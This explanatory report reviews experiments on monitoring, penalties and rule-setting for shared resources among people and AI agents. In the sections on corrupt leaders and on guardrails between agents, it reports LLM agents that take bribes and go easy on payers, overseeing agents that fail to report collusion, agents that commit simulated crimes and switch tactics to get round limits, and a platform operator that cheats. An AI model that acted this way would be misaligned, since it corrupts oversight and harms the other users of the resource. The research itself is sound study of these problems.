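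| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The programmes trained local monitors and paid them for regular reports, which went to residents and usually also to whoever managed the resource. According to UMBC, an American university, monitors in Peru received monthly phone alerts about deforestation detected by remote sensing. After 12 to 15 months, the researchers measured the resource itself, for example through forest loss, water pollutants or the electricity used by wells.

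Monitoring reduced use and increased people's knowledge of the resource and their satisfaction with it, though Slough and colleagues call all these effects modest. In a research brief on the trials, Purohit reports that the effects were largest where overuse was most acute. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship (people's norms against damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it), which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

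In five countries, at least 80% of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell over the year. The local partners had a weaker presence there, and the measuring instruments failed in some places. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* also found less monitoring where residents or their leaders had trouble coordinating.

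No new penalties were common to all the programmes, and the monitors mostly reported on the resource, not on named users. The deterrence condition therefore can't fully explain why use fell. Existing penalties may have become more credible, or people may have used less once they knew the resource was in poor condition. Conditional cooperators also need to know what others are doing before they can respond. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* suggests this may be why communication helped less in earlier experiments when users had less information.

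However, more information does not always help. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways for people in a laboratory game to share information about their use, and found that voluntary sharing could lead to lower extraction than compulsory sharing.

### Reputation among artificial agents

If other agents can see who overuses a resource, a bad reputation may act as a penalty. McKee, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), with groups of five playing the game mentioned earlier, where apples grow only if players clean a river. In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike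 and this record was missing or, for the artificial agents, scrambled.

The artificial agents got an extra reward for reputation:

−*α* × (amount by which the agent cleaned less than average) − *β* × (amount by which it cleaned more)

Here *α* was about 2.7 and *β* about 0.18, so an agent was penalized about 15 times as heavily for doing less than its share as for doing more. McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition and had 120 people play in both conditions. People and agents alike cleaned more and collected more apples when they were identifiable. They did so by taking turns at the river rather than dividing it into territories.

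The agents cared about their standing because the researchers had built that concern into their reward. The result shows that visibility can get such agents to cooperate, not that it would give a purely selfish agent a reason to do so. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, adds the limitation that the agents' record counted only cleaning, so they did not have to work out which behaviour deserved a good reputation. The people may also have had a motive besides reputation, since players could give up 4 points to fine someone 40, and it is easier to punish the right person when everyone is identifiable.

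Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave reputations to 20 language-model agents, some with selfish instructions and some with cooperative ones. The agents met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, could gossip about it to others, and decided whether to stay in contact. Ren and colleagues removed parts of this system to see which mattered, with five runs of each version:

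| Version | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Participation in an energy-saving programme | Successful investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Assessments only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from the assessments. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive and so gave little warning of cheats.

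Reputation worked in this experiment partly because cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off agents with low scores. Cutting off an agent wouldn't protect a lake, because an agent that nobody talks to can still fish. For reputation to protect a shared stock, a bad record has to limit the agent's access, for instance by reducing its quota. Neither the river game nor Ren and colleagues' scenarios have a stock that agents can deplete by taking too much, so these experiments don't show whether reputation would restrain harvesting.

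### What artificial agents may lack

Artificial agents are often easier to observe than villagers. If every harvest goes through one program, the program can log them all. The probability of detection is then 1, so a penalty slightly above 5 tons is enough to deter an overuse worth 5 tons. But the log misses any harvest taken outside the program, and the penalty won't deter an agent that doesn't take it into account.

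A villager remembers paying a fine, but many agents keep no memory between sessions and may not know that anyone has penalised them. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for how agents could jointly maintain a store of knowledge, makes this point and concludes that the system must enforce penalties by restricting access instead of relying on agents to learn from them. It also notes that having an identity banned has few social consequences for an agent. These arguments are plausible, but the paper's simulation did not test its penalties.

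Blocking an agent's access limits the damage whether or not the agent understands why it was blocked. For a penalty to deter a language-model agent, the text the agent reads must include the rule, the chance of inspection and its own record. A reinforcement learner must encounter the penalty during training, because a fine after training takes part of its harvest without changing its policy. If an agent has no lasting identity or no concern for its standing, its operator is the better target, because the operator loses money when its agents lose access and can retrain or replace them.

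### A leader who takes payments

Even perfect detection achieves little if the punisher is corrupt. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) studied this in 4,320 games, with groups of five agents that all used either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 10 new points and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed point gave every agent, including the contributor, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the version of the game. One agent was the leader throughout, always saw what everyone had contributed, and could fine the others up to a limit per round.

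In some games, members could also offer the leader private payments with a note attached. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the payer. In other games, a scripted free-rider replaced one member, contributing nothing and offering the leader one point every round. Baltaji and Varshney told all the agents to maximise their own earnings. They told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings as well, or to put the group's earnings first.

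Each version ran with and without disclosure. With disclosure, all agents could see everyone's past contributions, the offers to the leader, whether the leader had accepted them, and the fines. The notes stayed private. Without disclosure, members saw only their own results and the offers they were involved in. The table shows the group's average earnings per round, first without disclosure and then with it. A group in which nobody contributes or pays fines earns 50.

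| Model and leader's goal | No payments | Payments possible | Payments and a scripted free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, own earnings | 92.5, 98.4 | 84.7, 78.5 | 72.2, 61.2 |
| GPT, own and group | 84.8, 88.6 | 79.7, 78.5 | 66.7, 58.5 |
| GPT, group first | 97.2, 98.3 | 91.8, 90.0 | 74.7, 72.1 |
| Claude, own earnings | 83.3, 81.8 | 73.7, 76.5 | 60.7, 58.0 |
| Claude, own and group | 75.1, 74.1 | 72.4, 73.0 | 60.2, 56.5 |
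| Claude, group first | 65.6, 70.0 | 63.2, 69.0 | 61.5, 56.2 |

Disclosure had mixed effects when members could make payments and there was no scripted free-rider. It clearly lowered earnings in one case (GPT leaders pursuing their own earnings) and raised them in another (Claude leaders who put the group first). With the free-rider, earnings were lower with disclosure in all six cases, and five of the drops were too large to attribute to chance.

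GPT's leaders were lenient with members who offered them a payment. Without disclosure, leaders pursuing their own earnings fined free-riders 7.7 points on average if they had offered nothing, but only 1.8 if they had offered a payment. A member who keeps all 10 points instead of contributing them gains 7, 5 or 3 points, depending on the project's return. A fine of 7.7 is enough to deter this, but a fine of 1.8 plus a one-point payment is too little even at the highest return, where the gain is 3. This comparison is rough because the fines are averages over all three returns. Leaders told to put the group first were lenient in the same way, with average fines of 2.3 for free-riders who had offered nothing and 0.7 for those who had offered a payment.

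Disclosure let the other members see that paying the leader worked. With a scripted free-rider and a leader that pursued its own earnings, GPT members' average contribution fell from 6.3 points without disclosure to 3.2 with it, and their offers to the leader rose ninefold. Claude's members hardly ever offered payments, and its leaders were not more lenient with those who did. Yet under two of the three kinds of leader, Claude's members also contributed less when they could see the free-rider, even though leaders were fining it. This resembles conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more or less depending on what they see others contribute.

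Baltaji and Varshney disclosed the members' behaviour and the leader's decisions together, so they can't tell which caused the harm. Showing some groups only the contributions and others only the fines would separate the two. The game also has no shared stock to deplete, since everyone gets new points each round. On a lake, members who saw a cheat go unpunished would have another reason to take more, because the fish they left might not be there next month.

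### Who monitors the monitor

Ostrom argued that monitors should be users themselves or be accountable to the users. This condition had the strongest support in Cox and colleagues' review.

In Baltaji and Varshney's game, GPT's leaders were lenient even though they were users who shared in the project. A member's full contribution was worth 3 to 7 points to the leader, more than a payment of one or two. The leader could also have kept the payment and fined the member anyway. Disclosure let the members see this leniency, but they could not dismiss the leader or cut its pay. They could respond only by contributing less or by making payments of their own.

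Accountability requires both information and the power to act on it. Baltaji and Varshney cite a 2026 study by Seyedin and colleagues in which agents elected their leaders. Leaders who wanted to keep their position made private deals with voters, but full disclosure of the results made them keep their promises. Elections without disclosure may therefore just create another opportunity for private deals.

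A monitor's incentive to inspect also depends on how it is paid. The official in Törbel kept half of the fines, which gave him a reason to look for cheats. But if the fine is 20 tons, a monitor that keeps half and spends 1 ton on each inspection profits only when more than one harvest in ten breaks the rule. A monitor paid only from fines will therefore stop inspecting once nearly everyone obeys. The field trials avoided this by paying monitors for their reports, whether or not they found anything wrong.

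A simple program can do much of the monitoring of artificial agents. Comparing a logged catch with a quota takes no judgement, and agents cannot persuade the program to ignore a violation. A language model is a riskier choice, even when it has no reason to cheat. Baltaji and Varshney cite work by Kaushik and colleagues in which overseeing agents failed to report collusion in public channels.

When a case needs judgement, the users or their operators can audit a sample of the monitor's decisions. The deterrence condition also applies to the monitor. If it can gain one point by overlooking a violation and the auditors check one decision in twenty, the penalty for being caught must exceed 20 points. Researchers could test whether this oversight was what Baltaji and Varshney's game lacked by adding a version in which members see the leader's decisions and can vote to replace the leader.

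## Punishing overuse

Once a monitor catches an agent taking too much, someone has to penalise that agent. The deterrence condition gives the smallest penalty that makes overuse unprofitable. We can't tell from it whether users will give up some of their own gains to punish one another, whether they will punish the agents that took too much, or whether the punished agents will then take less.

### Fines with and without discussion

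In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied these questions with people who could talk, fine one another, or do both. In each round, players divided tokens between outside work, which paid a fixed wage, and a shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in. The resource was the same in every round, so overuse lowered that round's earnings but did not deplete the resource.

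Ostrom later summarised the results in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. The table covers the games in which each player had 25 tokens:

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum gain they achieved |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine one another | 39% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | 93% |

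The negative figure means that players would have earned slightly more by leaving the resource alone.

A player had to pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents. Purely selfish players would never pay it, because the whole group shares any benefit. The players paid often, and more often when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to it. Most fines went to the heaviest users. A few went to light users, apparently from players who had been fined and guessed who had fined them.

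The 39% doesn't account for fees and fines, and once Ostrom subtracted them, the gain disappeared. A single discussion beforehand raised the result to 85%, or 69% after fees and fines. The discussion probably helped because it gave players an agreed limit to enforce. Groups reached 62% by talking before every round, so the fines added little.

In the last row, four groups chose to adopt an agreement, and their members broke it only 4% of the time. Two other groups could have adopted one but did not, and they reached 56%. Groups that agree may be more cooperative to begin with, so the agreement may not explain the whole difference.

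### Why penalties start small

Even an agent that tries to obey will sometimes take too much, for example because it misreads the stock. Suppose an honest agent does this in 5% of months, while a dishonest one overfishes on purpose in half of them. The table shows the chance that each is expelled within ten months:

| Expulsion at | Honest agent | Dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|
| First offence | 40% | 99.9% |
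| Second offence | 8.6% | 98.9% |
| Third offence | 1.2% | 94.5% |

Expelling agents at their first offence would remove two of every five honest agents. Waiting for the third offence keeps nearly all the honest agents and still removes almost every dishonest one.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, as they might be for a villager who miscounts. But a software fault can make an honest agent take too much every month, so that it reaches its third offence as quickly as the worst cheat. Johnson's proposal for a shared store of knowledge therefore handles broken agents separately from hostile ones.

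Fines can rise in the same way. In a theoretical example based on the prisoner's dilemma, Harré adds a penalty of *λk* to a defector's loss, where *k* grows with that agent's violations and *λ* sets the severity. Suppose an agent at the lake gains 5 tons each time it overfishes, *λ* is 2 tons, and *k* is the number of offences so far, including the current one. The fines for the first three offences are then 2, 4 and 6 tons, so the agent loses more than it gains on the third.

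Harré suggests letting the count *k* fade with time, so that old mistakes stop counting. But an agent could exploit this. If the count returns to zero every year, the agent can overfish twice a year and still profit, gaining 10 tons for a penalty of 6. That may be acceptable, since the group can make up for an occasional excess of 5 tons by taking less the next month. However, an operator with ten agents could have each of them overfish twice a year in turn, so the rule-maker should count offences per operator.

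Field evidence for graduated sanctions is moderate, because more than a third of the failed communities in Cox and colleagues' review had them too. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (2024), Van Klingeren and Buskens used a laboratory game to compare graduated penalties with strict ones, and penalties the researchers imposed with penalties the players chose. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, but the evidence for letting players choose was only partial. The players were people, and artificial agents may respond differently to a mild first penalty.

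### When a third offence comes too late

Starting with light penalties is dangerous when a single user can do great damage. Suppose four agents at the full 100-ton lake take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 30. They leave 30 tons, which grow to 60. In the second month they ask for 70 tons again and empty the lake. A rule that expels an agent at its third offence never takes effect, because the fifth agent has committed only two.

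A smaller excess leaves time to react, but waiting still has a cost. If the fifth agent takes 15 tons a month, the lake holds 90 tons after one month, 70 after two and 30 after three. The consequences for the other four depend on when they expel it:

| Expulsion after | What the other four can take while the lake refills |
|---|---|
| First offence | Their usual 40 tons the next month |
| Second offence | 20 tons the next month |
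| Third offence | Nothing the next month and 10 tons the month after |

If the group takes *x* tons too many each month, 50 − 7*x* tons remain after the third harvest. Any monthly excess above about 7 tons therefore empties the lake before a three-offence rule can stop it. This limit applies to the whole group, so two agents that each take 4 tons too many exceed it.

A rule-maker can deal with this by basing penalties on the size of the excess as well as the number of offences. For example, an excess of a ton or two could bring a warning, while the program that controls the harvest refuses any request above 15 tons. Ostrom's principle already allows for this, since penalties under it rise with both the seriousness and the number of violations.

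### How a penalty changes what a learner does

A fine lowers a reinforcement learner's estimate of what the fined action is worth. Suppose a Q-learning agent considers only this month's reward and has learned that taking 15 tons is worth 15 and taking 10 is worth 10. A new rule then fines the agent 20 tons each time it takes 15, leaving a reward of −5. If the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, the estimate falls from 15 to 13, then to 11.2, then to 9.6. After three fines, the agent prefers to take 10 tons.

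At this point the aversion is weak. If the agent tries 15 tons again at random and nobody fines it, the estimate rises to 10.1 and the agent goes back to overfishing. If the fines continue until the estimate is close to −5, it takes 14 unpunished catches in a row to make the agent prefer overfishing again. Enforcement should therefore continue for some time after overuse seems to have stopped.

Graduated fines also require the agent to observe its own record. An agent that can't see how many offences it has committed learns a single value for overfishing, based on the average fine it has received, so it can't learn that the next fine will be larger.

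If the agents have to punish each other, they must also learn to do that, which is harder. Suppose one agent gives up 1 ton each time it fines another for taking 5 tons too many, and the offender stops after three fines. The 5 tons that then stay in the water grow to 10, and if the five agents share them equally, each gets 2. The punisher has given up 3 tons before it receives anything, so it may learn to stop punishing before the offender learns to stop overfishing. The others get the same 2 tons without giving up any, which researchers call second-order free-riding.

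The apple harvest recovered when agents could use the beam to remove rivals, but not when the beam only fined them. This may be partly because removing a rival leaves more apples for the agent that fired, while a fine gives that agent no immediate benefit.

### Teaching agents to enforce rules

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, an early study of learned enforcement, Vinitsky and colleagues let every agent see all the punishments in the group. Each agent trained a classifier to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and had an additional, built-in motivation to punish as the group did. Shared norms emerged, and the researchers examined when those norms benefited the group. Because these agents learn from what others punish rather than from what damages the resource, newcomers to a group that happened to punish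 restraint would learn to punish it too.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) studied agents that foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. They avoided the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those that ate it, because the punishment came sooner than the poison's effects.

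The researchers then added a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry. This rule raised the group's total reward because it gave agents more practice at punishing, and agents learned to comply with rules only after others had learned to enforce them. The experiment shows how enforcement can speed up learning, but not that it can resolve a conflict of interest, because the poison harmed the agent that ate it, whereas overfishing harms everyone.

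*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025), a later simulation study, examined where punishers should concentrate their effort. Players on a grid could contribute to a common fund in overlapping groups of five, and they tended to copy neighbours who earned more. Some punishers always imposed the same fine, while others doubled both the fine and its cost to themselves depending on how many members of a group contributed.

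Punishers who doubled their fines in groups where at least half the members contributed eliminated free-riders at fines 10% to 20% lower than punishers who doubled them in groups where fewer than half did. They saved their resources where free-riders dominated and used them at the edges of cooperative areas, where they could win over neighbours. Neither method worked above a certain cost of punishing. The players in this model copy strategies instead of learning from their own rewards, and their fund has no stock to deplete. If the result also holds for a shared resource, it supports enforcing a rule strictly while most agents still obey it.

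### Language models that choose whether to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tests whether language-model agents will join a group that allows punishment, and what they do there. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent did the following:

1. It joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. It received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's fund, which grew by 60% before being split equally among the group's members.
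3. If it had joined the group with sanctions, it could spend up to 20 further tokens on other members. Each token either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

If everyone contributed everything and nobody spent anything on sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round. If nobody contributed, each would earn 40. The instructions did not say what the agents should aim for, and the agents could not talk. The researchers compared them with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 study by Gürerk and colleagues:

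| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the last rounds | 1.66 | not comparable |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
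| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models in the last five rows all contributed less than the four models that answer directly. When o1-mini agents played together, they gradually stopped contributing and left the group that had sanctions. The reasoning in one o1-mini response was that contributing nothing would earn the most in the group without sanctions, because nothing there enforced cooperation.

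Among the o3-mini versions, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. The high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each, while the others had five each. The results therefore show a difference between these two sets of models more clearly than an effect of reasoning.

People mostly punished, but every model gave more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment costs the group 4 tokens. Agents running o3-mini at high effort contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each without punishment, but they earned 37.0. This is less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed, so punishment apparently cost them more than they gained by cooperating. Ostrom and colleagues' players also spent their gains on fines when they could not talk first.

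We can't tell from these figures whether the sanctions caused the contributions. Llama's agents nearly always chose the group with sanctions and contributed almost everything, but o3-mini at medium effort also always chose that group and contributed only about half. The agents also got new labels every round, so none of them could recognise a repeat offender or raise its penalty. A test of graduated sanctions would have to give each agent a lasting label.

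### Punishment without a gain in cooperation

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model family. The title refers to a theory that ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about others: a level-1 player responds to players who don't think strategically, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and each token put in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In one version, players could afterwards pay 1 token to take 3 from another player anonymously.

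In an earlier experiment with people, this option raised contributions in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Teo found no such gain in the models:

| Size, in billions of adjustable values | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

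Most of the agents contributed a good deal without any threat, so their contributions could fall further than people's could. Their contributions could also have risen, but they didn't for agents of any size.

Contributions fell partly because punishment was poorly targeted. At three of the six model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gave them a reason to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, and its contributions fell less than those of any other model except the smallest. Poor targeting doesn't fully explain the decline, since the 3-billion model punished high and low contributors about equally and had the largest drop.

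Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, so they were not taking revenge. Calling the penalty a "fee", a "deduction" or "points" made no consistent difference.

Another possible reason is that the agents hardly noticed the penalties. In Teo's sample prompts, an agent's history lists what everyone contributed and what the agent earned, but doesn't list punishments separately. An agent may have had to work out from lower earnings that someone had fined it, and why. Teo's program also counted any answer it couldn't parse as no punishment, so the agents may have tried to punish more than Teo recorded. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about stronger ones.

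None of these games has a resource that users can exhaust. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) comes closer, with a common pool of 100 units and a sanctioning stage after each harvest. Every agent sees what the others took and can spend 1 token to remove 2 from another agent. According to the prompt, agents may sanction players "who over-extracted". This wording may prevent the poorly targeted punishment that Teo observed, but it also suggests whom to punish. Comparing it with a neutral wording would test whether agents can work that out themselves.

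### Refusing an action instead of punishing it

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town. Ten agents, all using the same Grok model, moved around, talked, worked and voted. They could also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. These acts are aggression rather than overuse, but the comparison is relevant to any rule that a program can enforce.

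With prevention, the program refused every crime before it took effect. With punishment, the crime went ahead, and a victim or witness could report it. If the report was proven, the offender lost some of its Influence, a score that affected its pay. In one version, the chance of proving a report matched the real rate for that crime in New South Wales, Australia, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In another, every action left a signed record, so any true report was proven.

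In the first comparison, agents could report crimes only at the police station. The table gives totals for five runs of each version:

| Version | Crimes by all agents | Crimes by all agents except Anchor | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 17 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent with instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation, committed about 90% of the crimes in this comparison. In its reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict.

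The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, although hardly any of their crimes led to a proven report. The threat may have influenced them more than the penalties did, because the prompt told every agent how enforcement worked. It therefore also gave a stronger warning whenever proof was certain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of certain proof.

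Few agents walked to the police station, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues let them report from anywhere. About a third of crimes led to a report. With the signed record, 92% of reports were proved, compared with 42% without it. Agents also committed fewer crimes with the record in four of the five pairs of runs. But Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and did not change its behavior. After half of all penalties, the penalized agent committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time.

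A simple explanation is that the expected penalty was smaller than the gain, so the deterrence condition was not met. By the researchers' estimate, an act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make intimidation unprofitable. Anchor's behaviour therefore does not show that a sufficient penalty would have failed, although its instructions suggest that points mattered little to it.

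In this second comparison, reporting also carried a risk, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. If users of a lake had to report one another, they might need protection, such as confidential reporting.

Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite show that penalties can influence language models, but not reliably. One study compared ways of keeping trades honest among 18 agents and found that having a mediator guarantee each deal worked better than costly sanctions or a court. In another study, agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they believed the punishment was more severe, though each made only a single decision. Costly punishment also helped one model sustain cooperation in a donation game.

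To prevent overuse at the lake, the program hands out no more than each agent's quota, so the limit applies from the start rather than after a third offence. But prevention stops only the actions that the rule covers. In one run in the town, agents that had used up a limited allowance for intimidation began punching instead. Similarly, the catch limit at the lake would not stop agents from registering copies or fishing through another route.

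Whoever runs the program also has to be honest. In a final experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and had the one running the platform cheat. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against others. When every organisation checked each action on a shared record, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record and all three designed its rule system, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run. They did not let agents attack the protocol itself.

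### Finding out why a penalty fails

When agents keep overusing a resource despite penalties, a tester can change one thing at a time to find out why. The following checks assume that taking 15 tons from the lake instead of 10 brings a fine:

| Possible reason | What to change | What to expect if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse still pays | Raise the fine or inspect more often, until the expected fine exceeds 5 tons | Overuse drops once the fine exceeds the gain |
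| The agent doesn't know its record | Add its past offences and the next fine to what it observes | Overuse drops after the first offence |
| The agent misreads the rule | Ask what it would keep after taking 10 tons and after taking 15, then correct any mistake | Agents that answered wrongly overfish less after the correction |
| The agent has no stake in its catch | Instruct it to maximise what it keeps after fines | The same fine begins to work |

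The tester should do the first check before the others, because their results are of little use while overuse is profitable. The tester has to retrain a reinforcement learner after each change. The third check applies only to agents that can answer questions.

Testers should also run each version with the fines announced but never imposed, and with the fines imposed but not announced. If the announcement alone reduces overuse, the agents are responding to what they read, and the effect may fade in agents that remember earlier rounds and notice that nobody is fined. If only imposing the fines works, a new agent will have to overfish several times before it learns, and the lake's fish stock must be able to survive that.

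## Letting the agents agree on rules

A designer can write the limits and penalties for a group of agents, or let the agents write their own. Ostrom's principle of collective choice, under which users take part in changing the rules, supports the second option. Cox and colleagues found that users took part in this way much more often in successful communities than in failed ones. Laboratory groups that agreed on their own limits and fines came close to the best possible result.

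Users often know more than an outsider about the resource and about one another's needs. This could also be true of artificial agents, if they observe things that their designer doesn't. People may also follow a rule more willingly if they helped to choose it. This is less likely to be true of artificial agents, which have no obvious reason to follow a rule just because they voted for it.

Agents can agree on rules in several ways, listed here roughly from the least binding to the most:

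| Form | What the agents settle | What happens to an agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | A limit, in conversation | Others may complain |
| Shared norm | One written rule, by vote | Others may pay to punish it |
| Elected leader | Whose plan to follow | The leader may criticise it |
| Contract | Payments that depend on what each agent does | A program moves the payments |
| Law written as code | Limits, fines and membership | A program carries out the law |

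### Talk

In the lake scenario, talk alone can be enough to restrain the agents. Even a selfish agent does best by holding back if it expects the others to, and talking with them can give it reason to expect that. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, talk gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, because it does better by defecting even if its partner keeps a promise to cooperate.

Piatti and colleagues switched off the monthly discussion in GovSim for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. They found that communication cut overuse by 21% (22% elsewhere in their account). In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the amount the resource could replace.

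The comparison left out the models that were worst at preserving the resource, whose groups mostly ruined it before the first discussion. A tester could hold the discussion before the first harvest to see whether that prevents the collapse.

The agents used their conversations much more to set limits than to enforce them. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify each message, and it labelled 54% as negotiation, 45% as information, and only 1% as excuses or punishment. A human checker agreed with 72% of its more detailed labels in a sample of 100. An agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject. Some groups also set their limits lower than they needed to. GPT-4-turbo's agents, for example, tended to argue for limits below the sustainable share.

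### Voting on a shared norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, replaced conversation with a vote. In each round, every agent proposes a rule in words, the agents vote, and all of them receive the winning text. This takes two model calls per agent, fewer than a long discussion in a large group would need.

The agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, and nobody tells them how this will affect their later catches. They must eat a fixed amount each round and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. They can also see how some of the others are doing, which allows social learning, where agents imitate those that seem successful. The lake can replace at most 5% of its capacity per round in the harsh version and 15% in the rich one. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the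 stock collapses or any agent starves.

To separate the effects of voting and social learning, Gupta and colleagues removed one or both of them for three models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B:

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote and social learning | about 23 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

(The second figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0.)

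Social learning added little and may have undone some of the vote's benefit. An agent that takes 20 tons while the others take 10 does best that month, so agents that imitate success will copy the overuse. Voting alone did not help every model. With only a vote, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups lasted 32.3.

A run in this experiment also ends if an agent starves, so longer survival does not always mean less overuse. With only a vote, groups that started with selfish norms, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant, lasted 38.2 rounds on average. In the rich lake, some groups that started with altruistic norms caught too little to feed themselves.

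The agents also had to revise their rule. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1's groups quickly adjusted the effort level set by their norm, cautiously raised it after round 40, and often reached the 50-round limit. GPT-4o's groups hardly changed their norm and lasted about 30 rounds.

### Electing a leader

Agents can also vote for someone to propose the rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim, with eight agents and six rounds. Four of the agents are candidates with different personalities: altruistic (putting the group first even at its own expense), prosocial, individualistic and competitive (trying to get more than the others). Each candidate writes a plan for the lake, and the other four agents vote. The winner's plan appears in everyone's instructions, but each agent still chooses its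 own catch in private. Only the leader sees what everyone caught, and it reports this to the group, truthfully or not.

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with leaders that the researchers had appointed. But the results for GPT-4o show that this depended on whom the researchers appointed:

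| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Appointed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A prosocial appointee did much better than an elected leader. Elections beat the average appointee only because that average includes the competitive leader, whose groups emptied the lake almost at once. Without that leader, the appointees average 189. So a designer who can identify a good leader should appoint it, and elections are more useful when nobody can tell in advance which leader will be good.

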